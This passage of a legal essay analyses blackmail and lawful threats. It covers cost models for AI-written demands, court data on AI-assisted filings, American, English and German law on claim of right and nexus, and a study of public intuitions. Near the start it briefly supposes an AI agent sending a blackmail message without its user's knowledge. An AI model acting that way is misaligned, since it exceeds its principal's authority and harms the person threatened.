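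A bigger difficulty is that bluffing is common in ordinary bargaining. An employee who falsely says she will leave unless she gets a raise also obtains money by lying about her intentions. If bluffing blackmail is fraud, it isn't clear why her bluff isn't. The same problem arises with message E, in which the homeowner threatens a lawsuit she has ruled out, although the contractor does owe her the $2,400 and the law has its own rules about insincere threats to sue. The argument therefore explains why bluffing is wrong better than it explains why blackmail is.

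It does fit one case that is a problem for other theories. If an AI agent sends message D without the homeowner's knowledge, she has formed no intention about telling the wife, so the contractor would be paying to avoid something nobody had decided to do.

### When a threat pays

A simple model shows why the cost of a threat matters. Let *q* be the chance that the target pays, *D* the sum demanded, and *c* the cost of finding the leverage and sending the message. On average, the sender collects *q* × *D*, so the threat pays if

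*q* × *D* > *c*.

Suppose the demand is for $2,000 and one target in ten pays, so each threat brings in $200 on average. If a lawyer charges $300 for the letter, the sender loses an average of $100 per threat. If an AI agent can find the leverage and write the message for $1, the sender gains an average of $199. The share of targets who must pay for the sender to break even falls from 15% to 0.05%.

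The sender doesn't bear the targets' costs, such as reading the message, finding old records, asking a lawyer and worrying. Suppose these come to $50 for each target, whether or not the target pays.

| For each $2,000 collected | One target in 10 pays | One target in 1,000 pays |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 10 | 1,000 |
| Sender's costs at $1 each | $10 | $1,000 |
| Targets' costs at $50 each | $500 | $50,000 |

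Both campaigns are profitable, but in the second the targets spend 25 times what the sender collects. Economists would call this waste, and a thousand baseless threats to sue would be just as wasteful as blackmail.

The model also applies to people with good claims. If the homeowner thinks a letter has a 10% chance of making the contractor pay her $2,400, the letter is worth $240 to her. She won't pay a lawyer $300 to write it, so the contractor keeps money he owes her. If the letter cost $1, it would be worth sending.

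The model doesn't account for changes in *q*. A lawyer's letter shows that the sender was willing to spend money on the dispute. When anyone can send an equally polished letter for $1, targets may start to ignore all such letters. The British law firm HCR Law warns in *Can I Use AI To Help With My Dispute?* (2026) that a long or aggressive letter may harden the other side's position.

These figures also leave out liability. If each wrongful threat carried a 1% chance of a $5,000 penalty, the sender's expected costs would rise by $50. A campaign in which one target in ten pays would still make $149 per message, but one in which only one in a thousand pays would lose $49. The extra $50 hardly mattered when a letter cost $300, but when a message costs $1, the risk of a penalty may be the sender's main deterrent.

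The contractor might also retaliate by bringing his own claim or refusing to come back and fix the work. Reputation matters too, because people will eventually stop paying a sender who never follows through on threats. One who always follows through may collect more, but a lawsuit takes much more time than a message.

### Evidence from the courts

People can send demand letters without leaving a public record, so the best evidence on whether AI has increased the number of claims comes from lawsuits. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, leaving out cases brought by prisoners. (This is the economist Joshua Levy, not the Levy who writes about blackmail.) From 2005 to 2022, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year, the share was 16.8%. The number of such cases rose from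 an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that the same researchers later counted 29,323 such cases in 2026 by May.

Almost all the growth came from people bringing cases rather than defending them. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides stayed roughly level, so the new cases mostly added to the total. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, found a 49% increase in employment suits without lawyers in 2025.

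AI is a likely cause, although Shah and Levy don't claim to prove it. Everyone got access to the tools at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. But the increase was concentrated in cases where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and hardly appeared in patent and securities cases. All but six states exceeded their highest count from before the tools arrived. A program that detects AI-written text flagged one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, but 18% of a sample from early 2026, which included complaints by lawyers.

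The other side's work has increased as well. By the second quarter of 2025, each case brought or defended without a lawyer produced 38% more court filings and orders in its first six months than before the tools arrived. The increase was 23% in cases with lawyers, and Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers are using AI too. If so, each page may also cost less to answer, but each side may have more pages to read, and Congress has not added many judges.

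### Who gains from cheaper claims

The benefit to people of being able to sue more easily is less clear. Shah and Levy found that plaintiffs and defendants without lawyers still won outright in under 1% of the cases that ended within six months. But settlements in such cases rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, and their share rose from roughly 20% to 23%. Some of those settlements presumably went to people with good claims who would once have given up. Others may have gone to people with weak claims because paying them cost less than fighting, but the court data don't show which settlements were which.

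Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used features of the complaints, such as vocabulary and sentence length, to identify those that AI had probably helped to write. Among free-form complaints in completed cases, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints cited more law, but the people who filed them were no more likely to win. AI may be better at legal language than at setting out facts that support a claim, or it may encourage people to file weak cases by agreeing with them too readily. The data can't show which explanation is right.

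About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared before in Cohen-Sasson's sample, compared with 70% of other complaints, so the new claimants don't seem to be mostly serial litigants. They don't seem to be mainly the poorest either. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers who had their court fees waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But the total number of plaintiffs without lawyers grew by more than half, which implies that the number with waivers still rose by roughly 30%.

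Cohen-Sasson adds that getting a hearing can matter to people even if they lose, and that if the success rate holds steady, more people will succeed as more people file. But in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says it is unclear whether people are getting more justice in substance.

Federal courts are also a poor guide to a dispute over $2,400. A federal lawsuit costs $405 to file and must meet demanding rules, while most small claims go to state and local courts. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in those courts but have not measured it. A demand letter is even easier to send, because it has no filing fee and no judge reads it first.

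If *c* has fallen as much for letters as it seems to have for complaints, society could raise it again, for example by charging $300 for every demand. The fee would stop someone who sends a thousand baseless threats, but it would also stop the homeowner from sending message A. A penalty only for wrongful threats would let her ask for her $2,400 at a cost of $1, if courts could tell her message from the others.

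## How the law tests the link between threat and demand

Courts try to distinguish a demand like the homeowner's from blackmail, and most legal systems do this by examining the demand. One test is whether the target owes the money, or at least whether the sender believes so. Lawyers call this belief a claim of right. Another test is whether the threatened act is related to what the sender is claiming, a connection that American courts call a nexus.

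The homeowner has a claim of right to $2,400, the sum she demands in every message except D. A lawsuit over the defective work and a complaint about it to the licensing board both have a nexus to that claim, but the contractor's unpaid tax and his affair do not. Jurisdictions disagree about whether a sender needs both a claim and a nexus, and whether some threats are criminal no matter what the target owes.

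### The Model Penal Code

The *Model Penal Code* (1985) is a draft criminal code that the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted in 1962 and later published with notes. It isn't law by itself, but it had influenced 34 new state codes by 1983.

Section 223.4 makes it theft to obtain property by any of seven kinds of threat, including threats to commit a crime, to accuse someone of one, to expose a damaging secret, and to cause an official to act. A union leader who threatens a strike to get money commits the offence if the money isn't for the members, as in Lindgren's example. The last kind is a threat to "inflict any other harm which would not benefit the actor". This wording excludes an employee who threatens to leave for a better job, and it comes close to Ginsburg and Shechtman's rule that people may threaten to do what would bring them a material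 benefit.

Someone who threatens an accusation, an exposure or official action has a defence if they honestly claimed the money as compensation for harm done in the circumstances those threatened acts concern, or as payment for property or lawful services. Messages A and B both qualify, because the lawsuit and the licensing complaint concern the work that harmed the homeowner. Her claim only has to be honest, so she keeps the defence even if the repairs turn out to cost $1,900.

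Section 212.5, on criminal coercion, covers threats that unlawfully restrict what someone does, whether or not money is involved. The sender has a defence if they believed the accusation or secret to be true, or the official action to be justified, and wanted only to make the target behave "in a way reasonably related to the circumstances". The Code's examples include making good a wrong and stopping further misbehaviour. A wife's friend who threatens to expose the husband's affair unless he ends it would probably have this defence, but the guest who wants him to mow the lawn would not.

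Message C threatens to report unpaid tax that has nothing to do with the defective work, so the compensation defence in section 223.4 seems to fail. But section 223.1 excuses anyone who acts under "an honest claim of right" to the property, and according to the notes, this defence applies to every form of theft. Read literally, section 223.1 would excuse the homeowner whatever she threatens, because she believes the contractor owes her $2,400. That reading would also make the careful wording of section 223.4 largely redundant.

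Message C could also be an offence under other provisions of the Code. Paying for repairs isn't reasonably related to a tax debt, so the threat could be criminal coercion, which is usually a misdemeanour. If the unpaid tax is an offence, section 242.5 also makes it a misdemeanour to take money for not reporting it, unless the sender takes no more than they believe is due for harm the offence caused. The contractor's tax offence did the homeowner no harm. On this reading, message C is an offence under the Code, but a less serious one than stealing $2,400.

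### Differences between American statutes

Robinson and colleagues compared the blackmail laws of the fifty states, the District of Columbia and the federal government, and sorted the laws by the demands they cover and the excuses they allow.

| Demands covered | Excuse for the sender | Jurisdictions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money or other action | Broad, including making the target stop or correct misconduct | 19 | Pennsylvania |
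| Money or other action | Narrow, for compensation or property due to the sender | 10 | Tennessee |
| Money or property | In effect, only for compensation or property due to the sender | 13 | Arizona |
| Either range | None stated | 10 | Kansas |

Small differences in a statute's wording can decide a case like message C. In the texts that Robinson and colleagues reproduce, Arizona requires the sender's claim to arise from the circumstances that the accusation or official action is about. Tennessee excuses anyone who reasonably claimed appropriate compensation for harm, and its text doesn't mention that connection. So the homeowner seems to have a defence to message C in Tennessee but not in Arizona.

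States also differ on what the sender has to believe. Under the New York State Senate's *Coercion; defense* (2014), someone who threatens to have another person charged with a crime must reasonably believe the charge is true. Their sole purpose must be to get that person to take reasonable action to right the wrong behind the charge. The Model Penal Code would accept an honest but unreasonable belief.

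The counts date from 2010, and California has since extended its statute to demands for sexual acts and images. The law in the broad category is also stricter in practice than it sounds. Robinson and colleagues put some states there because their statutes use words such as "malicious" or "wrongful", which seem to leave room for good faith. Vermont is one of these states, but its highest court upheld the conviction of Harrington, who wrote to a husband on behalf of a wife with a real claim to a divorce.

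They also read California's requirement of a "wrongful use of force or fear" as allowing for good faith. But in *People v. Beggs* (1918), the California Supreme Court held that a real debt does not excuse a threat to accuse the debtor of a crime, even if the debt arose from that crime. A homeowner in California therefore has to be more careful than the classification suggests.

### Federal law and the nexus test

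Section 873 of the federal criminal code is the strictest of these laws on its face. It punishes anyone who demands or receives money under a threat of informing against "any violation of any law of the United States", or in exchange for not informing. The maximum sentence is a year in prison. The section makes no exception for a sender with a good claim. It also doesn't require a threat, so someone who accepts an offender's offer of hush money commits the crime too.

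If the contractor's unpaid tax is federal, these words cover message C. They also cover a worker's threat to report an employer to the Labor Department unless it pays the overtime it owes, though few people would call that worker a blackmailer. Prosecutors seldom use the section. TRAC, a service that compiles federal court records, listed only two prosecutions for part of the 2026 fiscal year. Prosecutors' restraint protects people like the worker, as a claim-of-right defence does elsewhere.

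A different federal statute, section 875(d), covers threats to reputation that cross state lines, if the sender has an "intent to extort" money. A federal appeals court in New York interpreted that phrase in *United States v. Jackson* (1999). Autumn Jackson, who was 22, said that the entertainer Bill Cosby was her father. He had helped support her and pay for her education. In 1997 she threatened to sell her story to a tabloid unless he paid her $40 million. Cosby's lawyer, working with the FBI, had her sign a settlement for $24 million, and agents then arrested her.

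The court accepted that some threats to a person's reputation are not extortion, even when the sender wants money. A customer may threaten to complain publicly about a defective product, and a private club may threaten to post the names of members who haven't paid their dues. A threat to reputation made to get money is wrongful if the sender has no plausible claim of right to the money, or if the threat has no nexus to that claim.

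The jury in Jackson's trial had not heard this test, so the court at first overturned her conviction. Later that year it reinstated the conviction, concluding that the missing instruction could not have changed the verdict. Even if Cosby was her father, he no longer owed support to an adult daughter, and selling the story had no connection with any plausible claim to $40 million.

The club example shows how much the nexus test allows. Posting a list of debtors isn't a legal remedy and works only by embarrassing people, but the court accepted it because the embarrassing fact is the debt itself. White's theory supports drawing the line there because a member who pays removes the reason for the posting, while paying Jackson would not have changed whether her story should be published.

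### Lawyers who demanded too much

The same court applied the test to a lawyer in *United States v. Avenatti* (2023). Michael Avenatti represented Gary Franklin, a youth basketball coach whose team had lost its sponsorship from Nike. In 2019 Avenatti told Nike's lawyers that he would hold a press conference accusing the company of secretly paying the families of amateur players. Nike could prevent it by paying Franklin $1.5 million and hiring Avenatti and another lawyer, for at least $15 million, to investigate the company. Franklin didn't know about the demand for an investigation.

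Avenatti argued that he had only been negotiating a settlement, but the court upheld his convictions. Franklin may have had a claim against Nike, but the jury could find that Avenatti had no claim to the millions he wanted for himself. Someone who bargains for another person has to rely on that person's claim of right, which doesn't cover a private payment to the negotiator. Lindgren would say that Avenatti was using his client's bargaining chip for his own gain.

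*Flatley v. Mauro* (2006) was a civil case. Dean Mauro, an Illinois lawyer, represented a woman who said that the dancer Michael Flatley had raped her. Mauro wrote to Flatley threatening a lawsuit and worldwide publicity unless he settled. He also warned that any immigration, tax or social security offences that came to light would be reported to the authorities. Mauro later told Flatley's lawyer that a settlement would require a seven-figure payment.

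Flatley sued Mauro for extortion, and Mauro tried to have the suit thrown out under a California law that protects speech connected with litigation. The California Supreme Court refused because it found that Mauro's letter and phone calls were extortion as a matter of law. Mauro had threatened to accuse Flatley of a crime unless he paid, and to expose offences unrelated to any injury to Mauro's client. It didn't matter whether the accusations were true. The court stressed that the facts were extreme and that it was not condemning every aggressive demand letter.

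Two California appeal decisions from 2013 show how the line between a lawful demand and extortion has moved since. In *Mendoza v. Hamzeh*, a lawyer told a former manager to repay money that the lawyer's client accused him of taking, or face a lawsuit and reports to prosecutors and the tax authority. The court held that this was extortion, even though the letter was much milder than Mauro's. In *Malin v. Singer*, a lawyer threatened to sue two businessmen for embezzlement, in a complaint that would name their sexual partners. The court held that this was not extortion, because the client alleged that the men had used company resources to arrange sexual encounters with those partners.

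The second letter was probably the more frightening of the two, but its embarrassing facts were part of a civil claim that the client was entitled to bring. The first lawyer had offered to withhold a criminal report if the demand was met. California law thus permits many threats of humiliating lawsuits but very few threats of prosecution.

### From Denyer to the Theft Act

English judges disagreed about the same issue in the 1920s and 1930s. The Motor Trade Association fixed car prices and kept a "stop list" of dealers who undercut them. Its members boycotted anyone on the list. *Blackmail and "Economic" Analysis* (Block and McGee, 1998) recounts that in 1926 an association official named Denyer offered to keep a garage owner off the list for £250. Denyer was prosecuted for demanding money with menaces. His lawyer argued that someone with a right to harm a competitor's trade may ask for money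 instead. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, called this "precisely the reverse of the truth" and upheld the conviction.

Lord Justice Scrutton attacked the decision in a later civil case. He imagined a landowner who accepts £1,000 from a neighbour not to build a house that would spoil the neighbour's view, and thought it absurd that the neighbour could recover the money. He treated blackmail over a crime differently because an agreement to conceal a crime is itself illegal. A minister later acknowledged in the UK Parliament that the two senior courts disagreed.

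The House of Lords sided with Scrutton in *Thorne v Motor Trade Association* (1937), holding that the association could demand payment for leaving a trader off the list if it was genuinely enforcing its trade policy. Abuse of the rules would still be criminal, and according to an e-lawresources summary, an extortionate fine might have changed the result. Lord Atkin said that the sender must have "some legitimate purpose other than the mere acquisition of money".

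Block and McGee find this remark baffling, because businesses exist to make money. But Atkin's distinction makes sense if the association would have wanted to boycott a price-cutter whether or not anyone paid. In that case, the fine was a substitute for a boycott that the association already had a reason to carry out. Whether the association should have been free to fix prices is a separate question, and modern competition law would forbid the scheme.

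Atkin also said that the sender has to justify the demand, not the threat (quoted in Gatehouse Law's *The final word on lawful act duress*). Parliament made both relevant when it rewrote the offence in section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968*. Someone commits blackmail by making an "unwarranted demand with menaces" in order to gain something or cause a loss. The demand is unwarranted unless the sender believes that there are reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. The maximum sentence is fourteen years.

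Both parts depend on what the sender actually believes. A homeowner who is wrong about the contractor's debt can still believe that she has reasonable grounds to demand payment. She must also believe that her threat is a proper way to press the demand. A lack of connection between the two counts against her here, because few people sincerely think that a threat about a neighbour's tax affairs is a proper way to settle a building dispute. Someone who does think so may be innocent.

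In *R v Harvey* (1981), the defendants had paid for cannabis but received worthless material, so they kidnapped the seller's family and threatened to kill them. The Court of Appeal held that people can't believe a threat is proper if they know that the threatened act would be a crime. The ruling covers debt collectors who threaten violence, but not people who threaten to do something lawful. For lawful threats, the English test is more lenient than Tennessee's toward a sender with unusual moral views, although a jury may not believe that the views are sincere.

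### Undoing a bargain made under threat

A threat that isn't a crime may still let the target cancel the resulting contract. The UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021) narrowly limited this right in business disputes. Times Travel, a small agency that depended on selling the airline's tickets, said the airline owed it commission. In September 2012, the airline gave notice ending their contract and cut the agency's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60. Both steps were lawful. The airline then offered a new contract in which the agency gave up its past claims. The agency signed but later tried to cancel the contract for duress.

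To succeed, the claimant had to show that the airline had used illegitimate pressure, that the pressure caused it to sign, and that it had no reasonable alternative. Only the first point was in dispute. Lord Hodge, for the majority, found that English courts had recognized two kinds of case in which pressure is illegitimate even though the threatened act is lawful.

In one kind of case, the sender uses knowledge of a crime by the target, or by a close relative of the target, to get a personal benefit. For example, a bank let a father know that his son might be transported for life for forging the father's signature, and the father took on the son's debts. In the other kind, the sender faces a claim from the target and uses improper means to leave the target no choice but to drop it. A company's former chairman, for instance, used forgery and false evidence to obstruct its liquidators until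 they agreed not to sue him.

The airline had done nothing comparable. The trial judge found that it genuinely but wrongly believed it no longer owed the largest of the commissions. Lord Burrows would have allowed some duress claims over demands made in bad faith, but agreed that this claim failed. According to JD Supra, the majority held that bad faith about a legal entitlement is not enough without a further element, such as a misleading act or a breach of duty. Lord Hodge did not want judges to decide what is socially acceptable in commercial bargaining.

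The result is hard on small firms. It is easier to defend when a market has many suppliers than when the weaker party's business depends on a single airline. But a general rule against exploiting a strong position would also have been difficult to limit, because almost every commercial negotiation involves some pressure.

Message C looks like the first kind of case if the unpaid tax is a crime. But the relatives in the older cases took on debts that weren't theirs, while the contractor already owes the homeowner $2,400, so an English court might be reluctant to make her give the money back.

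American contract law is stricter about threats of prosecution. The UK Supreme Court quotes the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of that law, which classes any threat of criminal prosecution as improper, but a threat to sue only if it is made in bad faith. So a victim who threatens to report a real crime unless the culprit pays for the damage may have a good defence to a criminal charge but still end up with a settlement the culprit can cancel.

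### Means and ends in German law

Section 240 of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who unlawfully compels another person to do something by force or by threatening serious harm. A threat to do something lawful can qualify. The coercion is unlawful only if using that threat for that purpose is *verwerflich*, or reprehensible, so judges must consider the means, the end and the relation between them.

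A creditor may normally threaten a criminal complaint about the fraud that created the debt, but threatening to report an unrelated offence to collect the same money is typically reprehensible. Extortion, a separate crime under section 253, also requires the sender to seek an unlawful gain. So the homeowner who sends message C is probably guilty of coercion but not extortion, because she wants only what the contractor owes her. German law directly makes a distinction that the Model Penal Code makes only through a combination of several sections.

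The German approach also covers proposals that look like offers. In 1983 the Federal Court of Justice considered a store detective who had caught a teenage girl shoplifting and offered to stop the report if she slept with him. He had no duty to stop it, so she was no worse off than if he had said nothing. The court held that his proposal could still be coercion, which avoided the argument about baselines that makes blackmail hard to classify as a threat.

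In 2013 the same court upheld a lawyer's conviction under section 240 for letters sent in bulk on behalf of companies that entered people in prize draws. The letters threatened recipients with a possible criminal complaint for fraud unless they paid money they did not owe. "Reprehensible" is a vague standard for an offence that carries up to three years in prison, but it lets a judge consider the whole proposal, including how the sender used a lawyer's authority to frighten people.

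### Rules for those who threaten on another's behalf

Lawyers and debt collectors must obey rules that don't bind their clients. California's Rule 3.10, which took effect in November 2018, forbids lawyers to threaten criminal, administrative or disciplinary charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute. Administrative charges include a complaint to any agency that can suspend a licence or impose a fine. A lawyer for the homeowner therefore may not send message B or message C, even if everything in them is true and closely connected with her claim. The lawyer may threaten to sue and may file a complaint with the board, but may not use the complaint as a bargaining tool.

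The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states have adapted, takes a more permissive view. Its older code forbade lawyers to threaten criminal charges solely to gain an advantage in a civil matter, but the ABA left that ban out of the rules it adopted in 1983. Formal Opinion 92-363, from 1992, confirms that a lawyer may raise the possibility of criminal charges if they relate to the civil claim. The lawyer must have good grounds for both the claim and the charges, and must not suggest any improper influence over the prosecution. The lawyer may also agree not to report the crime as part of a settlement, where the law allows that.

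The opinion is advice and can't override a state's rules or its extortion statute. A lawyer who relied on it in California could face both professional discipline and a lawsuit like Flatley's. The Bar Association's opinion lets a victim's lawyer mention an obvious and relevant fact, and relies on the nexus to prevent abuse. California's rule is easier to follow, because the lawyer doesn't have to judge how close the nexus is, but it also keeps some honest claimants from using, through a lawyer, leverage they could have used themselves.

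The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 forbids debt collectors to threaten any action they cannot legally take or do not intend to take. The Act mainly covers people who regularly collect debts for others, including lawyers. Someone who receives an illegal threat can sue for any losses and up to $1,000 more. Courts can judge a collector's intentions from its records, for example by checking how often it has sued over debts of a similar size.

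### Threatening a lawsuit and not meaning it

The debt collection law doesn't cover message E, in which the homeowner threatens a lawsuit that she has already ruled out. It applies only to debts that consumers owe for personal, family or household purposes, and the contractor's liability comes from his business. If the work had been good and the homeowner hadn't paid for it, a collection agency that sent her the same bluff on the contractor's behalf would break the law.

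General fraud laws don't fill the gap well. The Model Penal Code defines theft by deception to include creating a false impression about one's "intention or other state of mind", which fits message E exactly. But the homeowner has an honest claim of right to the money, which is a defence to every form of theft in the Code. The bluff would be theft only if she knew the contractor owed her nothing.

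Even then, federal extortion law may not apply. In *United States v. Pendergraft* (2002), a doctor and an associate threatened to sue a Florida county and supported the threat with false sworn statements. A federal appeals court held that this was not extortion. It noted that courts have their own penalties for people who sue in bad faith, and worried that prosecutors could otherwise turn many failed lawsuits into crimes. But those penalties apply only once someone has filed a suit, so they don't deter a sender who never means to go to court.

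A lawyer who sends message E runs a greater risk, because the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers to make false statements of material fact to other people. According to the rule's commentary, a statement made in negotiation about what settlement a client would accept is not ordinarily one of material fact. But saying that a client will sue, when she has said that she never will, is a more definite claim. A careful lawyer would write that the homeowner "reserves the right to sue", which is true and nearly as effective.

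### How the five messages fare

The table gives the likely result for each message if the homeowner sends it herself and if a Californian lawyer sends it for her.

| Message | Model Penal Code | England | Germany | Lawyer in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sue over the work | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| B: report the work to the licensing board | Allowed | Allowed if she thinks it proper | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
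| C: report unrelated tax | Probably a lesser crime than theft | Blackmail unless she thinks it proper | Probably coercion | Forbidden, and probably extortion if the tax is a crime |
| D: tell his wife | Extortion | Blackmail | Extortion | Extortion |
| E: sue, as a bluff | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear |

Message B is riskier in California and in states without a stated excuse, especially if the homeowner would be accusing the contractor of a crime, such as working without a licence. Under all of these tests, the contractor's other customers count for little. The homeowner's defence under the Model Penal Code is equally strong whether the faulty work is dangerous wiring or a badly painted door, because the money still compensates her for the harm she would report. Other laws may require her to report a hazard or make her promise of silence unenforceable,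 but the test of claim and nexus covers only the two people in the dispute.

Message D fails because the homeowner has no claim to $10,000 and the affair has no connection with her house. Lowering the demand to $2,400 would fix only the first problem. Under *Jackson* the threat would still be wrongful, because telling the contractor's wife has no nexus to the repairs. But in Tennessee the homeowner could argue that she was reasonably claiming compensation for harm, and the statutory text that Robinson and colleagues reproduce would support her.

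## How members of the public judge lawful threats

Most theorists of blackmail appeal to what ordinary people think. Berman, Katz, Fletcher and Lindgren all want their theories to fit common intuitions about particular cases, but they disagree about what those intuitions are. Robinson and colleagues ran an experiment to find out, and all four theorists helped them understand what the theories implied.

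### The experiment

The 129 paid participants read eleven short scenarios in a laboratory. In each, one man, Brian, threatens another, Victor. Participants rated whether Brian deserved "any degree of criminal liability" for the threat, from -3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely), with 0 for unsure.

| | Victor must | or Brian will | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pay $1,000 | report that Victor killed a man | +2.5 |
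| 2 | pay $1,000 for damaging Brian's car | sue him for the repair costs | -2.5 |
| 3 | come to work sober, get treatment and give to charity | tell their employer about Victor's drinking problem | -1.6 |
| 4 | pay $10,000 | reveal that Victor's expensive cupcakes come from a cheap mix | +1.3 |
| 5 | pay $4,000 for Brian's research | publish a damaging biography of him | +0.2 |
| 6 | pay $500 | expose his cheating in a police entrance exam | +1.6 |
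| 7 | withdraw his application to the police | expose the same cheating | -1.1 |
| 8 | cut down a tree that Brian dislikes | post photographs of Victor having sex | +2.3 |
| 9 | pay $1,000 | tell the head of their anti-smoking charity that Victor smokes | +0.7 |
| 10 | pay $1 | report that Victor killed a man | +1.5 |
| 11 | pay a large penalty for missed mortgage payments | have the bank foreclose on his house | -0.5 |

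Participants first filled in a separate questionnaire to check whether they read the scenarios as the researchers intended. Its questions included whether Brian's main reason for carrying out the threat would be wrongful, and whether he could make the same demand again. The researchers had rewritten the scenarios after dozens of small trials, and the average answer clearly contradicted their intention on only one point. Participants thought Brian could demand money from the exam cheat again, although he had offered to hand back the only evidence.

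The averages for the killing and the lawsuit, +2.5 and -2.5, look more decisive than they are because the researchers excluded 35 people who gave an unexpected answer to either scenario. The researchers used these two scenarios as quality checks because every theory in the comparison predicts the same answers to them. The article doesn't say whether the 129 participants include the 35 people excluded, but either way they were more than a fifth of those tested.

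Their other answers looked more like confusion than a belief that all blackmail should be legal. As a group, those who would not punish the threat to report a killing favoured punishing the threats about the cupcakes and the photographs, and only one person opposed liability in all eleven scenarios. But 29 people gave an unexpected answer about the lawsuit, the scenario closest to message A, so support for ordinary threats to sue may be less universal than lawyers assume.

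### What changed people's answers

The two police-exam scenarios show how much the demand matters. Brian and Victor have both promised to report cheats, and Brian picks up the sheet of notes that Victor used. Participants favoured liability when Brian asked for $500 but opposed it when he asked Victor to withdraw his application. Brian breaks his promise and hides the cheating in both cases, but a withdrawal keeps a cheat out of the police, while a payment lets him in. (Victor is also remorseful in the second case, which may have affected the answers.)

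The two workplace scenarios show the same pattern. Participants thought it would harm Victor about equally if his employer learned of his drinking or his smoking, since he could lose his job over either. They opposed liability when Brian demanded that he get sober and favoured it when Brian demanded $1,000. These results support the courts that look for a nexus between threat and demand. They also fit White's view that a demand is more acceptable when meeting it removes a reason for carrying out the threat.

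The cupcake scenario is closer to message D, the threat to tell the contractor's wife about his affair. Victor has never lied about his recipe, but the truth would ruin his bakery. Brian is free to tell the customers, who might well want to know, yet participants thought he deserved some punishment for demanding $10,000 to keep quiet.

Robinson and colleagues also correlated each participant's answers on liability with three other ratings the participant gave. The median correlation was 0.41 for the harm that carrying out the threat would do to Victor, but only 0.01 for the size of the demand and 0.06 for how badly Victor had behaved. So people were more willing to punish threats of greater harm, and didn't seem to care much how Victor had behaved.

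Even the demand for $1 produced an average of +1.5, which counts against Katz's and Fletcher's view that a trivial demand is not blackmail. But Brian wanted the dollar as an admission of guilt that he could use against Victor later, so the demand was more serious than a demand for $1 would usually be.

The scenarios provide little evidence about how people would judge messages B and C, in which the homeowner threatens to report the contractor to the licensing board or the tax authority. The car accident is the only scenario in which Victor owes Brian himself compensation, and there Brian threatens only to sue. We therefore don't know whether participants would have let a person with a good claim threaten an official report. None of the scenarios describes a bluff like message E either.

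### How well the theories did

The researchers compared the average answers with each theory's predictions. They mostly left out scenario 5, in which a literature professor offers to abandon a damaging biography if Victor covers the cost of the work so far. About 49% of participants favoured liability, 35% opposed it and 16% were unsure, so the average was too close to zero to count as a yes or a no. Participants had understood the scenario as intended but disagreed about the answer. The scenario closely resembles Rivlin's example of a journalist who offers to drop a story in return for payment for lost time. Rivlin also thought such cases could go either way.

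| Theory or code | Correct out of 10 | Cases it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | 10 | None |
| Berman | 9 | Bank penalty |
| Katz | 8 | Bank penalty, $1 demand |
| Lindgren | 8 | Drinking, withdrawal from the police exam |
| Feinberg | 7 | Cupcakes, smoking, withdrawal from the police exam |
| Isenbergh | 7 | Photographs, smoking, withdrawal from the police exam |
| Fletcher | 6 | $500 for cheating, photographs, smoking, $1 demand |

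Every theory gets the two quality checks right, so only the other eight scenarios distinguish between them. Tossing a coin would get four of those right on average, which is Fletcher's score. One of Fletcher's errors is arguably unfair, because participants thought Brian could repeat the $500 demand, and Fletcher would also condemn the demand if that were true. Isenbergh was writing about efficiency and never claimed to match public opinion.

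A simple count also doesn't show how strongly people felt. Across the nine scenarios that include the biography but not the quality checks, the average answer was +1.17 where Berman's theory predicts liability and -0.82 where it doesn't. For Fletcher's theory the averages were +0.78 and +0.43, so participants tended to favour punishment even in the cases Fletcher would permit. Lindgren's theory predicts liability in eight of the nine scenarios, and participants agreed with it only weakly, with an average of +0.63.

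Robinson and colleagues also scored other types of American statute. Laws like Arizona's, which cover only demands for money or property, gave the right result in nine cases but would not punish Brian for using the photographs to get rid of a tree. Laws like Tennessee's, which also cover other demands but excuse only people seeking what they are due, gave the right result in eight. They would punish Brian for making Victor get sober or withdraw from the exam.

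The Model Penal Code's perfect score is impressive but partly due to luck. The Code's coercion section doesn't cover a private banker's threat to foreclose, so it gives the popular answer without considering whether the banker's demand was fair or his motive was bad.

### The spiteful bank officer

That scenario is the only one in which Brian uses power that someone else has given him. He manages Victor's mortgage for a bank and is in love with Victor's wife. Victor has missed several payments, and Brian's bosses have authorized him either to refinance the loan or to impose a large penalty. Brian demands the penalty, which he assumes Victor can't pay, and says the bank will foreclose if Victor doesn't pay it. He hopes that Victor's wife will leave Victor once they lose the house.

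The average answer was -0.5, with 51.2% of participants against liability, 39.5% in favour and 9.3% unsure. On average, participants agreed that Brian's motive was wrongful. They also thought foreclosure would do Victor nearly as much harm as a report that he had killed someone. Berman's and Katz's theories both predict liability here. This is the one clear case in which most people recognized a bad motive and still would not punish the threat.

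Robinson and colleagues conclude that people regard some demands as legitimate whatever the sender's reasons. They also suggest combining Berman's test with Lindgren's, so that a threat is blackmail only if the sender has a bad motive and uses someone else's leverage. The second condition would excuse Brian because the bank had given him the power he used. But when the researchers asked whether an interested third party would have wanted something different from what Brian demanded, the average answer was very close to zero. Participants may have excused him for some other reason, such as thinking that the bank should fire him but the state should not prosecute him.

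The result is also less damaging to Berman's 2011 theory than to the 1998 version, because the researchers tested the theory by asking whether Brian's "primary reason for acting" would be wrongful, and the 2011 version no longer depends on motive. A banker could reasonably believe that a penalty for missed payments is justified, although Brian probably did not consider refinancing fairly.

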